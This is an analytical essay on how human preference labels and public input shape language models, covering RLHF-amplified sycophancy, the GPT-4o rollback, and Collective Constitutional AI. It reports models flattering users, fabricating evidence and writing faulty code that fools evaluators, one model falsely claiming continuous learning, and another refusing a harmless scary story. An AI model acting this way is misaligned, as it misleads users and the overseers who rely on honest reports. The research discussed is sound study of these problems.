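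The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a false, sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare correction explained nothing, while the sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a related reward model. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic response still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

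*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a mild preference in the labels can become a strong one in the assistant. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker.

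Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and an endorsement always earns 0.3 more reward than a correction. Training raises the endorsement rate to 25% if β is 1, 53% if β is 5 and 83% if β is 10, even though raters favour the endorsement only 57% of the time in all three cases. If the starting model almost never endorses the mistake, endorsements stay rare after the same training.

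Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher reward, though. Suppose an endorsement beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time but loses to the tenth 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its reward is slightly below the corrections' average, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins on the log-odds scale. Including a few excellent corrections among the responses that raters compare might therefore help.

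Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Increasing the number of samples made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and rarer on the rest.

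That helps explain a puzzling result in the 2023 study. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured fell, but during reinforcement learning some forms rose. If a reward model favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, its net effect on sycophancy depends on which prompts the developer uses.

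Preference labels are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning had begun. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did so to some degree. Since the later stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, this behaviour may begin before any preference label is involved. Yao and colleagues also found a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin.

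Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. This is the concern behind Schulman's question about who should do the labelling.

### Answers that raters cannot check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when raters have too little time to check a response. In one task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

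The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they trained one version with a general reward model, based on votes by users of a public chatbot website, and another with a reward model made for the task. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
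|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of them more. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained models than on earlier ones, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluator thought of.

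Wen and colleagues also report that the students' judgements of programs correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the programs worked (0.49).

Researchers have often cited this study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and question that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, so neither could tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86 to 88% of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argue for it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

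Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the passages made most of the difference. They repeated only the version with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check long documents either.

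That reply has some merit, but a person with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, unlike a reward model without the passage. The correction greatly weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. The evaluators had the whole passage, a financial incentive to be right and relevant skills, and they still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers on the reading task. If a developer had collected preference labels from them, many of those labels would have rewarded a fabricated quotation.

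### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues distinguish user feedback from the paid-rater feedback that developers use in standard RLHF. They accept that optimising for user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in released products. The best-known sycophantic release is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted that May, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

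The update combined several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour more agreeable responses.

OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. It did not publish how much weight it gave the ratings, or the results of training with each change alone. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The thumbs-up data therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the post doesn't show how much.

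Before OpenAI released the model, the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because users who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in a trial just as they do in training.

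### Immediate approval, considered judgement and later benefit

OpenAI's explanation, as Shapira and colleagues summarise it, was that training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. A preference label records what someone thought within a minute or two of reading a response. A developer may want to know what the person would think after checking the response, or whether it helped them, and the three can differ.

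Suppose a student asks an assistant to look at her history essay the night before it is due. One response praises the essay and suggests two small edits. Another rewrites the weak middle section. A third points to the paragraph where her argument breaks down and asks what evidence would repair it. Tired and anxious, she gives the first response a thumbs-up. The next morning she rereads the essay, notices the flaw in its argument and wishes she had the rewrite. Two months later she has to construct an argument alone in an exam, and the third response would have helped her most.

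None of these is automatically the right standard. If the student cares about tomorrow's grade and not about history, her judgement the next morning is the one to respect. Later outcomes also depend on more than the response, such as which questions the exam asks. But a developer who trains on thumbs-up data has chosen the first standard, perhaps without meaning to.

There is little direct evidence on how far these judgements diverge for chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes close. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured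 intentions, not behaviour, and a person who was in the right may have had nothing to repair. Still, participants gave higher ratings to responses that affected them in a way many might not endorse on reflection.

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues tried to bring the later judgement into training by showing evaluators a plausible simulated outcome of the advice, such as how a purchase turned out, before they gave feedback. Models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, in settings such as shopping and choosing a course. Simulating an outcome is easier than waiting for a real one, but the quality of the feedback then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

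*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on sycophancy, finds five ways of measuring it, and concludes that current work does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. Researchers may count a tactful reply as sycophantic even though its reader found it honest.

### When style is part of quality

Style is often part of what people want, so a preference for length or tone is not necessarily a bias. A frightened patient may need a calm explanation, and a beginner may learn more from a longer one. If the construct is "which response would you rather read", a preference for clear formatting is a valid answer. The developer makes an error when they interpret that preference as a judgement of accuracy.

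Style can also be real evidence of accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the researchers counted fewer factual errors in responses written in more complex language, so a rater would have been right to trust those responses more. Such a cue is reliable only until a developer rewards a model for it in training, because the model can then learn to produce complex language without the accuracy.

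Statistical control tries to separate the two. The analyst adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q(A) − q(B) + γd)))

Here q is the quality that remains after allowing for style, d is the difference in style between the responses, such as in length, and γ is how much raters seem to reward that difference. The analyst estimates these from many comparisons, then sets d to zero to predict the winner if the styles were equal. Arena, a website where people vote between responses from anonymous models, has published rankings since 2024 that control for length and formatting in this way.

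In the example at the start of this section, the control would remove the 0.8 for length, leaving A worse by 0.5 and B expected to win 62% of the time. But suppose half of that 0.8 came from useful details that B left out. A should then be worse by only 0.1, and B should win 52% of the time. The formula includes only the number of words, so it would remove the credit for useful details along with the credit for padding. A developer who trained on the corrected scores would penalise thoroughness.

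Experiments can show what raters are responding to better than formulas can. If an editor lengthens a response without adding information, any gain in preference comes from the length, though a reader may find the longer version easier to follow.

Lambert considers length and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. A program can count words and headings, but recognising sycophancy requires knowing what the user believes and whether the response endorses it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user who is wrong. In the example where endorsements earned 0.3 more than corrections, a penalty of 0.3 would be just enough to keep the endorsement rate at the starting model's 20%, but would not lower it.

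They have proved that this is the smallest change to training that prevents an increase, but they haven't tried it on a real assistant. The change also requires someone to establish that the user is wrong. A developer can look up a common misconception, but would need raters with enough time and skill to check an answer about a long document or a complicated program. The wrong answers got through in the first place because raters were short of both.

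## How the public is asked to write principles

A person who can't tell whether a program works can still say that an assistant should admit when it is unsure. Asking people for principles instead of labels therefore avoids some of the errors raters make when they check responses in a hurry. But someone still has to decide which people to ask, which of their statements to keep, and what those statements mean when a model applies them.

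The best-documented attempt took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans for rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it. They believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. Anthropic is unusually frank about the judgement calls behind each step in its earlier blog post, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023).

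### Screening the participants

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching on race. Participants had to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, some participants were confused and submitted off-topic or meaningless text.

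The screen limited the sample to Americans who were already reading and talking about AI in 2023. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weak support, since requiring people only to have heard of ChatGPT would have excluded 42% of the public, and this screen required more. The screen probably did reduce non-attitudes, because people who had never thought about chatbots would have had little to base a vote on.

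### Seed statements

The researchers started the vote with 21 seed statements of their own, because pilot participants who saw no examples had proposed rules that were out of scope. They based seven on the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models, which they call the Standard constitution. They thought the seed statements were unlikely to have affected the result much, since the final pool held 275 statements and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the seeds.

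The published texts suggest a larger effect. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the Public constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's document. Anthropic's post quotes one of those five, about respecting the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, as an example of a public principle that resembles one of the company's. The public voted for it, but the researchers had written it using the company's constitution as a model.

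Participants might have proposed several of the nine anyway. Some wrote their own statements against racism, for example. Still, the estimate that the two constitutions share about half their concepts partly reflects what the researchers themselves put in.

The researchers had tagged eight of the 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, historical injustice and support for democracy. None of the eight made it into the constitution in recognisable form, although one principle on misinformation also mentions conspiracy theories. Nine of the other 13 seeds made it in.

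### Voting and moderation

Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues present it as a way to scale up deliberation (*Polis*, 2021). It shows people one short statement at a time, and they choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". In this study's version, participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

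Staff at the Collective Intelligence Project then reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. They used criteria set in advance to remove duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. Where possible, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

They also removed requests that the training method couldn't carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. That makes sense for training a model, but it limits content validity because the constitution leaves out things that people wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with these decisions.

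The published participant numbers don't match. Polis sorted people into two opinion groups, and the paper's figure gives them 708 and 386 members. That makes 1,094 people, 92 more than the 1,002 participants reported. According to its caption, a similar figure in Anthropic's post shows the raw data from before the researchers removed invalid participants, so the paper's figure probably does too. The vote count may also come from the raw data. Both publications give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes is about 38 each for 1,002 people and just under 35 each for 1,094.

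### The tendency to agree

Some survey respondents agree with whatever statement they see, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Polis votes are vulnerable to it because every item is a proposal participants can accept with one click.

Suppose one participant in five agrees with every statement. A statement that 80% of the others support would get 84% agreement, and one that 50% of them support would get 60%. The two would still rank in the same order, so this acquiescence would do limited harm to the choice of statements, unless it were more common in one opinion group than in the other. It would do more harm to the claim that the public agrees with the statements, because it raises the agreement percentages.

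Participants didn't agree with everything, since they rejected statements that AI should have emotions or be an ordained minister. Two seed statements could have served as a check. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and the other was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Anyone who agreed with both was either acquiescing or not reading closely. Huang and colleagues released the voting data, but their paper doesn't report how many people agreed with both.

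### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus, or GAC. It favours statements that every opinion group supports over those that only the largest group supports. For a statement s and opinion groups 1 to n,

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × … × P(agree | group n, s)

Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of the group would vote "Agree". The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if no one in at least one group agrees. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement because only agreement counts.

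If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement, about 83% of all participants support it, but its GAC is only 0.57. GAC weights the groups equally, so each member of the smaller group has almost twice the influence of a member of the larger one. Huang and colleagues describe this deliberate choice as protection against a tyranny of the majority.

To decide how many public statements to keep, the team counted the distinct ideas in the Standard constitution, found 95, and aimed for the same number. Two people independently split the public statements into distinct ideas and then agreed on a single version. The team then took the statements with the highest GAC until they had 95 ideas. The last statement included had a GAC of 0.723.

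| Agreement in each group | GAC | Against a cut-off of 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 0.720 | Fails |
| 90% in each of three groups | 0.729 | Passes |
| 90% in each of four groups | 0.656 | Fails |

The last two statements both have 90% support overall and differ only in the number of groups. A statement with equal support in every group needs about 85% support to pass with two groups and about 92% with four.

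The researchers would not have kept 0.723 if Polis had found four groups, though. More groups lower nearly every score, and the team would simply have gone further down the list to reach 95 ideas. But the number of groups also affects the order of the list. In this invented example, Polis divides group B into two halves that hold the same views:

| Statement | Group A | Group B | GAC with two groups | GAC with B divided |
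|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be brief | 95% | 78% | 0.741 | 0.578 |
| Be thorough | 80% | 92% | 0.736 | 0.677 |

With the same votes, "Be brief" ranks first when people are sorted into two groups, and "Be thorough" ranks first when they are sorted into three. The ranking changes because splitting group B makes its opinion count twice. Polis normally tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. That is a sensible way to describe a crowd, but it doesn't show how much each group should count.

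Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They score a statement by its support in the group that likes it least, so splitting a group into two halves with the same views doesn't change the score. They also define groups by demographics, such as age band or political party, rather than by how people vote on the statements. However, this scoring lets a single small group block a statement that everyone else wants.

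Sampling error matters at least as much as the number of groups. If all 38,252 votes went to the 275 statements, each statement received about 139 on average, including about 49 from the smaller group. A statement with true support of 90% in one group and 80% in the other would then have a margin of error of about 0.11 on its group-aware consensus (GAC) score. The median statement scored 0.70, which is 0.023 below the cut-off, so chance must have decided many of the close cases.

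Statements submitted late had a further disadvantage. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, suggests adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, so that a statement without votes starts at one half. With this adjustment, a statement that five people in each of two groups all vote to support scores 0.735 and passes, while one with only four unanimous votes in each group scores 0.694 and fails.

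### Merging and rewording

Constitutional AI draws its principles at random, so an idea that appears in three of them has three times the influence of an idea that appears in one. To prevent this, three people independently merged similar statements and resolved disagreements by consensus. Anthropic says it isn't sure this was the right choice, because keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

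The merging left plenty of repetition. By a rough count, seven of the final 75 principles ask for truthfulness, accuracy or the avoidance of misinformation, while only one concerns people with disabilities. Nobody voted on how much each idea matters, though such a vote might have produced a similar ratio. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, one principle favours the response most likely to answer questions "without filter", and another rules out responses that show users how to harm themselves.

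Some of the merging is also hard to trace. The paper's appendix lists the statements behind each merged principle, but under the principle about accepting people of different races, ages and religions, it repeats two statements about asking the user for clarification.

Finally, the researchers reworded the statements for training. Participants had voted on sentences of the form "The AI should…", but the training method required the form "Choose the response that…". The researchers changed the wording as little as they could, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

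Even that small change in wording affects the meaning. Someone who agrees that an AI should be respectful has set a minimum, but the reworded principle favours the more respectful of two responses even when the other is already respectful. "Choose the response that is most friendly" does the same for friendliness, though people who want a friendly assistant may not want the friendliest one possible. The change weakens prohibitions. Participants had approved a rule against giving information without high confidence in it, but if both responses are guesses, the reworded principle still favours one of them.

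Anthropic considered a template asking which response was most consistent with the original statement. This would have kept the public's wording, but the team chose the style it knew worked in training.

Some principles are too vague to express much of a preference. The constitution includes principles for choosing the response that has "the most good qualities", or that is "more convenient" or "most acceptable". Konya and colleagues single out the first. Deciding which qualities are good is a value judgement, and the model applying the principle has to make it.

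Vague wording may also explain much of the agreement. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even split between agreement and disagreement. The median statement scored 0.25, and they suggest that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides". Liberals and conservatives can both vote for an AI that is fair and impartial without agreeing on any response to a question about gun control.

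### What training on the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on the Public constitution and one on the Standard constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, Anthropic's small model at the time. Everything else was the same, including the human labels for helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
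| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, a scale from chess, based on 500 human comparisons for each pair of models. The helpfulness ratings are practically equal. The Standard model's 22-point lead in harmlessness means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this lead only just statistically significant. The table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but they treat it as harmlessness in the text.

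The models differed most clearly in social bias. On BBQ, a test made up of questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, the Public model scored lower for bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, which include disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small.

The Public model's lower bias scores may partly reflect a greater readiness to decline to answer. When a question can't be answered from the information given, the unbiased response is to say so, and the Public model also declined more often on a separate test built from political opinion surveys. The researchers compared only one trained model per constitution, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

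On the opinion surveys, the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans than the Standard model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Public model's refusals. A model trained on public input can still get this result because the two tests measure different constructs. Participants had voted for an impartial assistant, which doesn't share their politics.

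None of these tests shows whether the model follows its constitution. The researchers acknowledge this repeatedly and offer examples instead. In some, they asked the model whether it agreed with a principle. The Public model endorsed the one about having high confidence in information, while the Standard model replied that it had no principles in that sense. But a model can endorse a principle without following it. Asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and added that it was continuously learning and getting smarter. The researchers count this as following a principle about learning from mistakes. But a model of this kind doesn't learn from its conversations, so the reply is misleading and breaks the principles on truthfulness.

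Choices the public had no part in also affected the models. The first versions of both answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, which Anthropic fixed by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data. Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts, a choice it calls "likely a mistake". Principles about creativity or accessibility had little bearing on those prompts.

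### Other ways of asking

Other projects have asked the public about AI in ways that measure different things.

| Method | What people do | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on statements | Agree or disagree with a sentence | Whether they endorse the sentence |
| Ranking statements | Put some sentences above others | Which ones matter more to them |
| Deliberation | Discuss an issue, then answer | What they think after hearing other people |
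| Eliciting values through cases | Explain how a model should treat a particular user | What they value in that situation |
| Voting on objectives | Judge outcomes and leave the rules to experts | Which results they want |

Ranking addresses two weaknesses of the Polis vote, because people can't rank everything first and have to say what matters more. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a project with OpenAI in June 2023, 1,000 Americans used a platform called All Our Ideas to rank statements that completed a sentence about making AI safe for the public. They ranked avoiding overreliance on systems that nobody fully understands first and worries about overbearing regulation last. Anthropic's team debated using the same platform for its constitution, but abandoned a working prototype shortly before the launch. Using it would have produced a constitution with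 priorities, and probably different principles.

Polis lets people vote on each other's statements but not reply to them, and Huang and colleagues say that real deliberation might have produced more considered views. Bergman and colleagues (2024) tried deliberation in *STELA*, holding group discussions of actual model responses with members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. The researchers then drew norms from what participants said. The discussions were meant to bring out reasons and context that a vote would miss, but they reached far fewer people.

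Deliberation can also work on a larger scale. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who gave their views on AI chatbots before and after deliberating. According to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, they met in 166 small groups, each country had a control group that did not deliberate, and the attitudes of AI users and non-users moved closer together.

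Control groups help to show that the discussion changed people's opinions, but not that the later opinions are truer, since people may also give way to confident speakers. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites research on other topics in which deliberation either reduced or increased polarisation, depending on who was in the group and on the setting.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot asks each participant how a model should respond to a particular user, such as a girl considering an abortion, and then asks for the reasons behind the answer. It summarises the reply as a value, meaning something to pay attention to in that situation. Other participants judge whether one value is wiser than another for the same case, and these judgements link the values into a "moral graph".

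In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, 89% said they felt well represented by the process. The method ties each value to a context, which the Polis statements lacked. But the chatbot helps write the values, so some of the wording comes from the model. Participants who said they felt represented were also judging the process, not the responses it would lead to.

Konya and colleagues divide the work between the public and experts. They argue that a person's preference for a response depends on both what the person wants and what effects they predict the response will have. In their example, Alice wants a user in a health crisis to survive, so she favours the responses that she thinks will help. If she is wrong about the medical facts, her choices misrepresent her aims, and she may seem to disagree with someone who wants the same thing.

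They therefore asked about 600 Americans for objectives on mental health, such as outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the first 300 people's statements, seven mental health experts refined them, and the other 300 people voted on them. Experts then wrote rules they expected to achieve the objectives, and a model scored responses against the rules. Its scores correlated at 0.841 with the experts' judgements of 65 responses.

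That figure is stronger evidence for the last step than for the middle one. Averaged across rules and objectives, the share of experts who thought a rule would help was only 35 percentage points higher than the share who thought it would hurt. The division of labour also requires separating facts from values, which is difficult in mental health. For example, whether a chatbot should urge someone to call a crisis line depends partly on what works and partly on how much weight to give that person's wishes.

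All of these projects asked for people's views over a limited period. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that a country developing its own model should revise the model's constitution repeatedly, with citizens taking part. A provision would be settled if deliberation converges on a text, underdetermined if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, and contested if groups, not just individuals, still disagree about values after informed discussion. A contested provision would keep the minority's wording beside the main text, and the same body would draft both so that the minority's version isn't worse written.

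Group-aware consensus eliminated both seed statements about individual liberty and the common good, leaving a constitution that doesn't mention the dispute. Under the proposal by Beltoft and colleagues, they could have stayed as a contested provision, but only if someone showed that the disagreement followed social position and not just the voting patterns Polis uses to form its groups.

So far the evidence for living constitutions comes from a simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith citizens held 75% of the seats on the deliberating body. The simulation tested resistance to sabotage, but not whether provisions written by real people would express what they want.

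### Endorsing a principle and judging a case

One of the Public constitution's principles is "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused and the Standard model wrote one. The people who voted for the statement behind this principle may have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten its users, or one that doesn't threaten them. Few of them probably wanted it to refuse requests for scary stories.

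Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the problem to law, where a rule becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases and deal with the ambiguities that come up. People who vote on a bare sentence do so before anyone has clarified it in this way. Huang and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

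The direct test would have the same people vote on a principle and then choose between a response that follows it and one that doesn't, without being told which is which. None of the projects described here reports such a test. In the Anthropic study, the closest result is that raters found the two models about equally helpful and the Standard model slightly less harmful. This gives no sign that people prefer responses shaped by the public's principles. But the raters were not the people who had voted, and nobody told them to consider the principles. With 500 comparisons, the study could also have missed a real preference of up to about four percentage points.

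Some indirect evidence suggests that agreement shrinks as the question becomes more specific. In the study by Konya and colleagues, 96 to 98% of the public supported the objectives, while 76% had supported an earlier policy on how a model should behave in the same field. They conclude that agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies. The comparison is imperfect because they discarded any objective with 75% support or less, and the policy came from a different process.

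The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* reports on three communities that wrote constitutions by the same method as in the Anthropic study: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison terms. The project used an existing model, without further training, to check and revise each response against the community's constitution. All three communities completed the process and seemed enthusiastic, but many of the same people then made little use of the resulting chatbot.

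The organisation gives several reasons for the low use. People mostly use chatbots alone and can prompt an ordinary one for what they need, and the project had no good plan for getting its chatbots to users. It also found that people agree easily on ideas such as "be fair" but find it much harder to say what those ideas look like in a response. Low use therefore doesn't prove that people disliked what their own principles produced. Some of the principles were quite specific. The former prisoners wanted a model that always puts advice from a lawyer ahead of contact with a parole officer, because what they tell a parole officer can be used against them. A rule like that comes from experience of particular cases, and a reader can tell whether a response follows it.

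## How principles are inferred from labels and reasons

Developers can also have raters choose between responses, then use a model to find principles that would explain the choices. Unlike principles that people vote on without seeing examples, these are based partly on responses that raters have read. But a choice between two responses reveals very little about the reason for it, so either the model has to infer the reason or the rater has to state it.

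### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a model starts with principles and produces labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with labels and search for a short list of principles from which a model can reproduce them. The list they want is the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

Here p_o is the set of raters' original choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices model M makes when it judges the same pairs by c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The limit n, usually five, keeps the list readable.

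There are too many possible lists of principles to try them all, so the method generates candidates and tests them. First, a language model looks at each pair along with the rater's choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these are near-duplicates, so the second step groups them by meaning and the third picks one at random from each group. In the fourth step, the model judges whether each remaining principle favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant, for every pair. The last step drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It then ranks the rest by the number of labels they match minus the number they contradict, and keeps the top n.

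The method works on simple invented preferences. Findeis and colleagues wrote 30 pairs in which the preferred response always favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, or lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 38% of the labels without a constitution and 87% with one inferred from the same pairs.

Real labels are harder to learn from. The researchers inferred a constitution from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with four raters each, and tested it on another 65. GPT-4o matched 68.5% of the test labels with the constitution and 72.6% without it. They had expected little improvement because GPT-4o had already learned preferences much like those in the dataset. When they reversed every label, GPT-4o matched 66.4% with a constitution and 26.9% without one.

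The constitution changed GPT-4o's choices in the reversed test, but this doesn't show that each principle was right. Taking the opposite of GPT-4o's own choices would have matched 72.3% of the reversed labels, so a single instruction to pick the worse response might have worked about as well as the inferred principles. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few contrary principles may be enough to make the model adopt an opposite persona.

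### How a bias becomes a written rule

If raters share a bias, a principle that describes the bias will help reproduce their labels. To look for such principles, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate and test 400 candidates on 1,000 pairs from PRISM and Arena. They picked the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on more than 13,000 pairs, including 7,490 from PRISM. The last column below gives the number that determines a principle's rank, calculated by multiplying their PRISM figures.

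| "Select the response that…" | Pairs where it applies | Labels matched on those pairs | Matches minus mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" | 96.9% | 57.7% | about 1,120 |
| "provides a numbered list format" | 17.7% | 71.6% | about 570 |
| "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" | 46.2% | 58.0% | about 550 |
| "contains redundant information" | 3.0% | 35.1% | about −70 |

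The principle about length would rank first of these four because it applies to nearly all the pairs, even though it's only slightly better than a coin flip on any one of them. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval, the method did produce a constitution that favoured verbose or redundant responses. A mild tendency in the labels then becomes an instruction, which a model may apply without accounting for how mild the tendency was.

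The best argument for inferring principles from labels is that a developer can read a biased principle and delete it, whereas a reward model trained on the same labels could learn the same bias without anyone noticing.

The wording of the length rule is probably wrong, though. When GPT-4o-mini found that one response contained redundant information, raters usually chose the other one. It also judged the length rule relevant to 97% of PRISM's pairs, but that many pairs are unlikely to have included an overly long response, because PRISM had asked models to use 50 words or fewer. GPT-4o-mini seems to have treated "overly lengthy" as "longer". If so, "choose the longer response" and "choose the response that is too long" would reproduce the same labels, even though liking detail is different from liking padding.

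Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can fit a dataset equally well, and a good fit doesn't show that raters used the principles. They also expect the method to miss some harmful biases, so the labels may be biased even if the constitution contains no objectionable rule.

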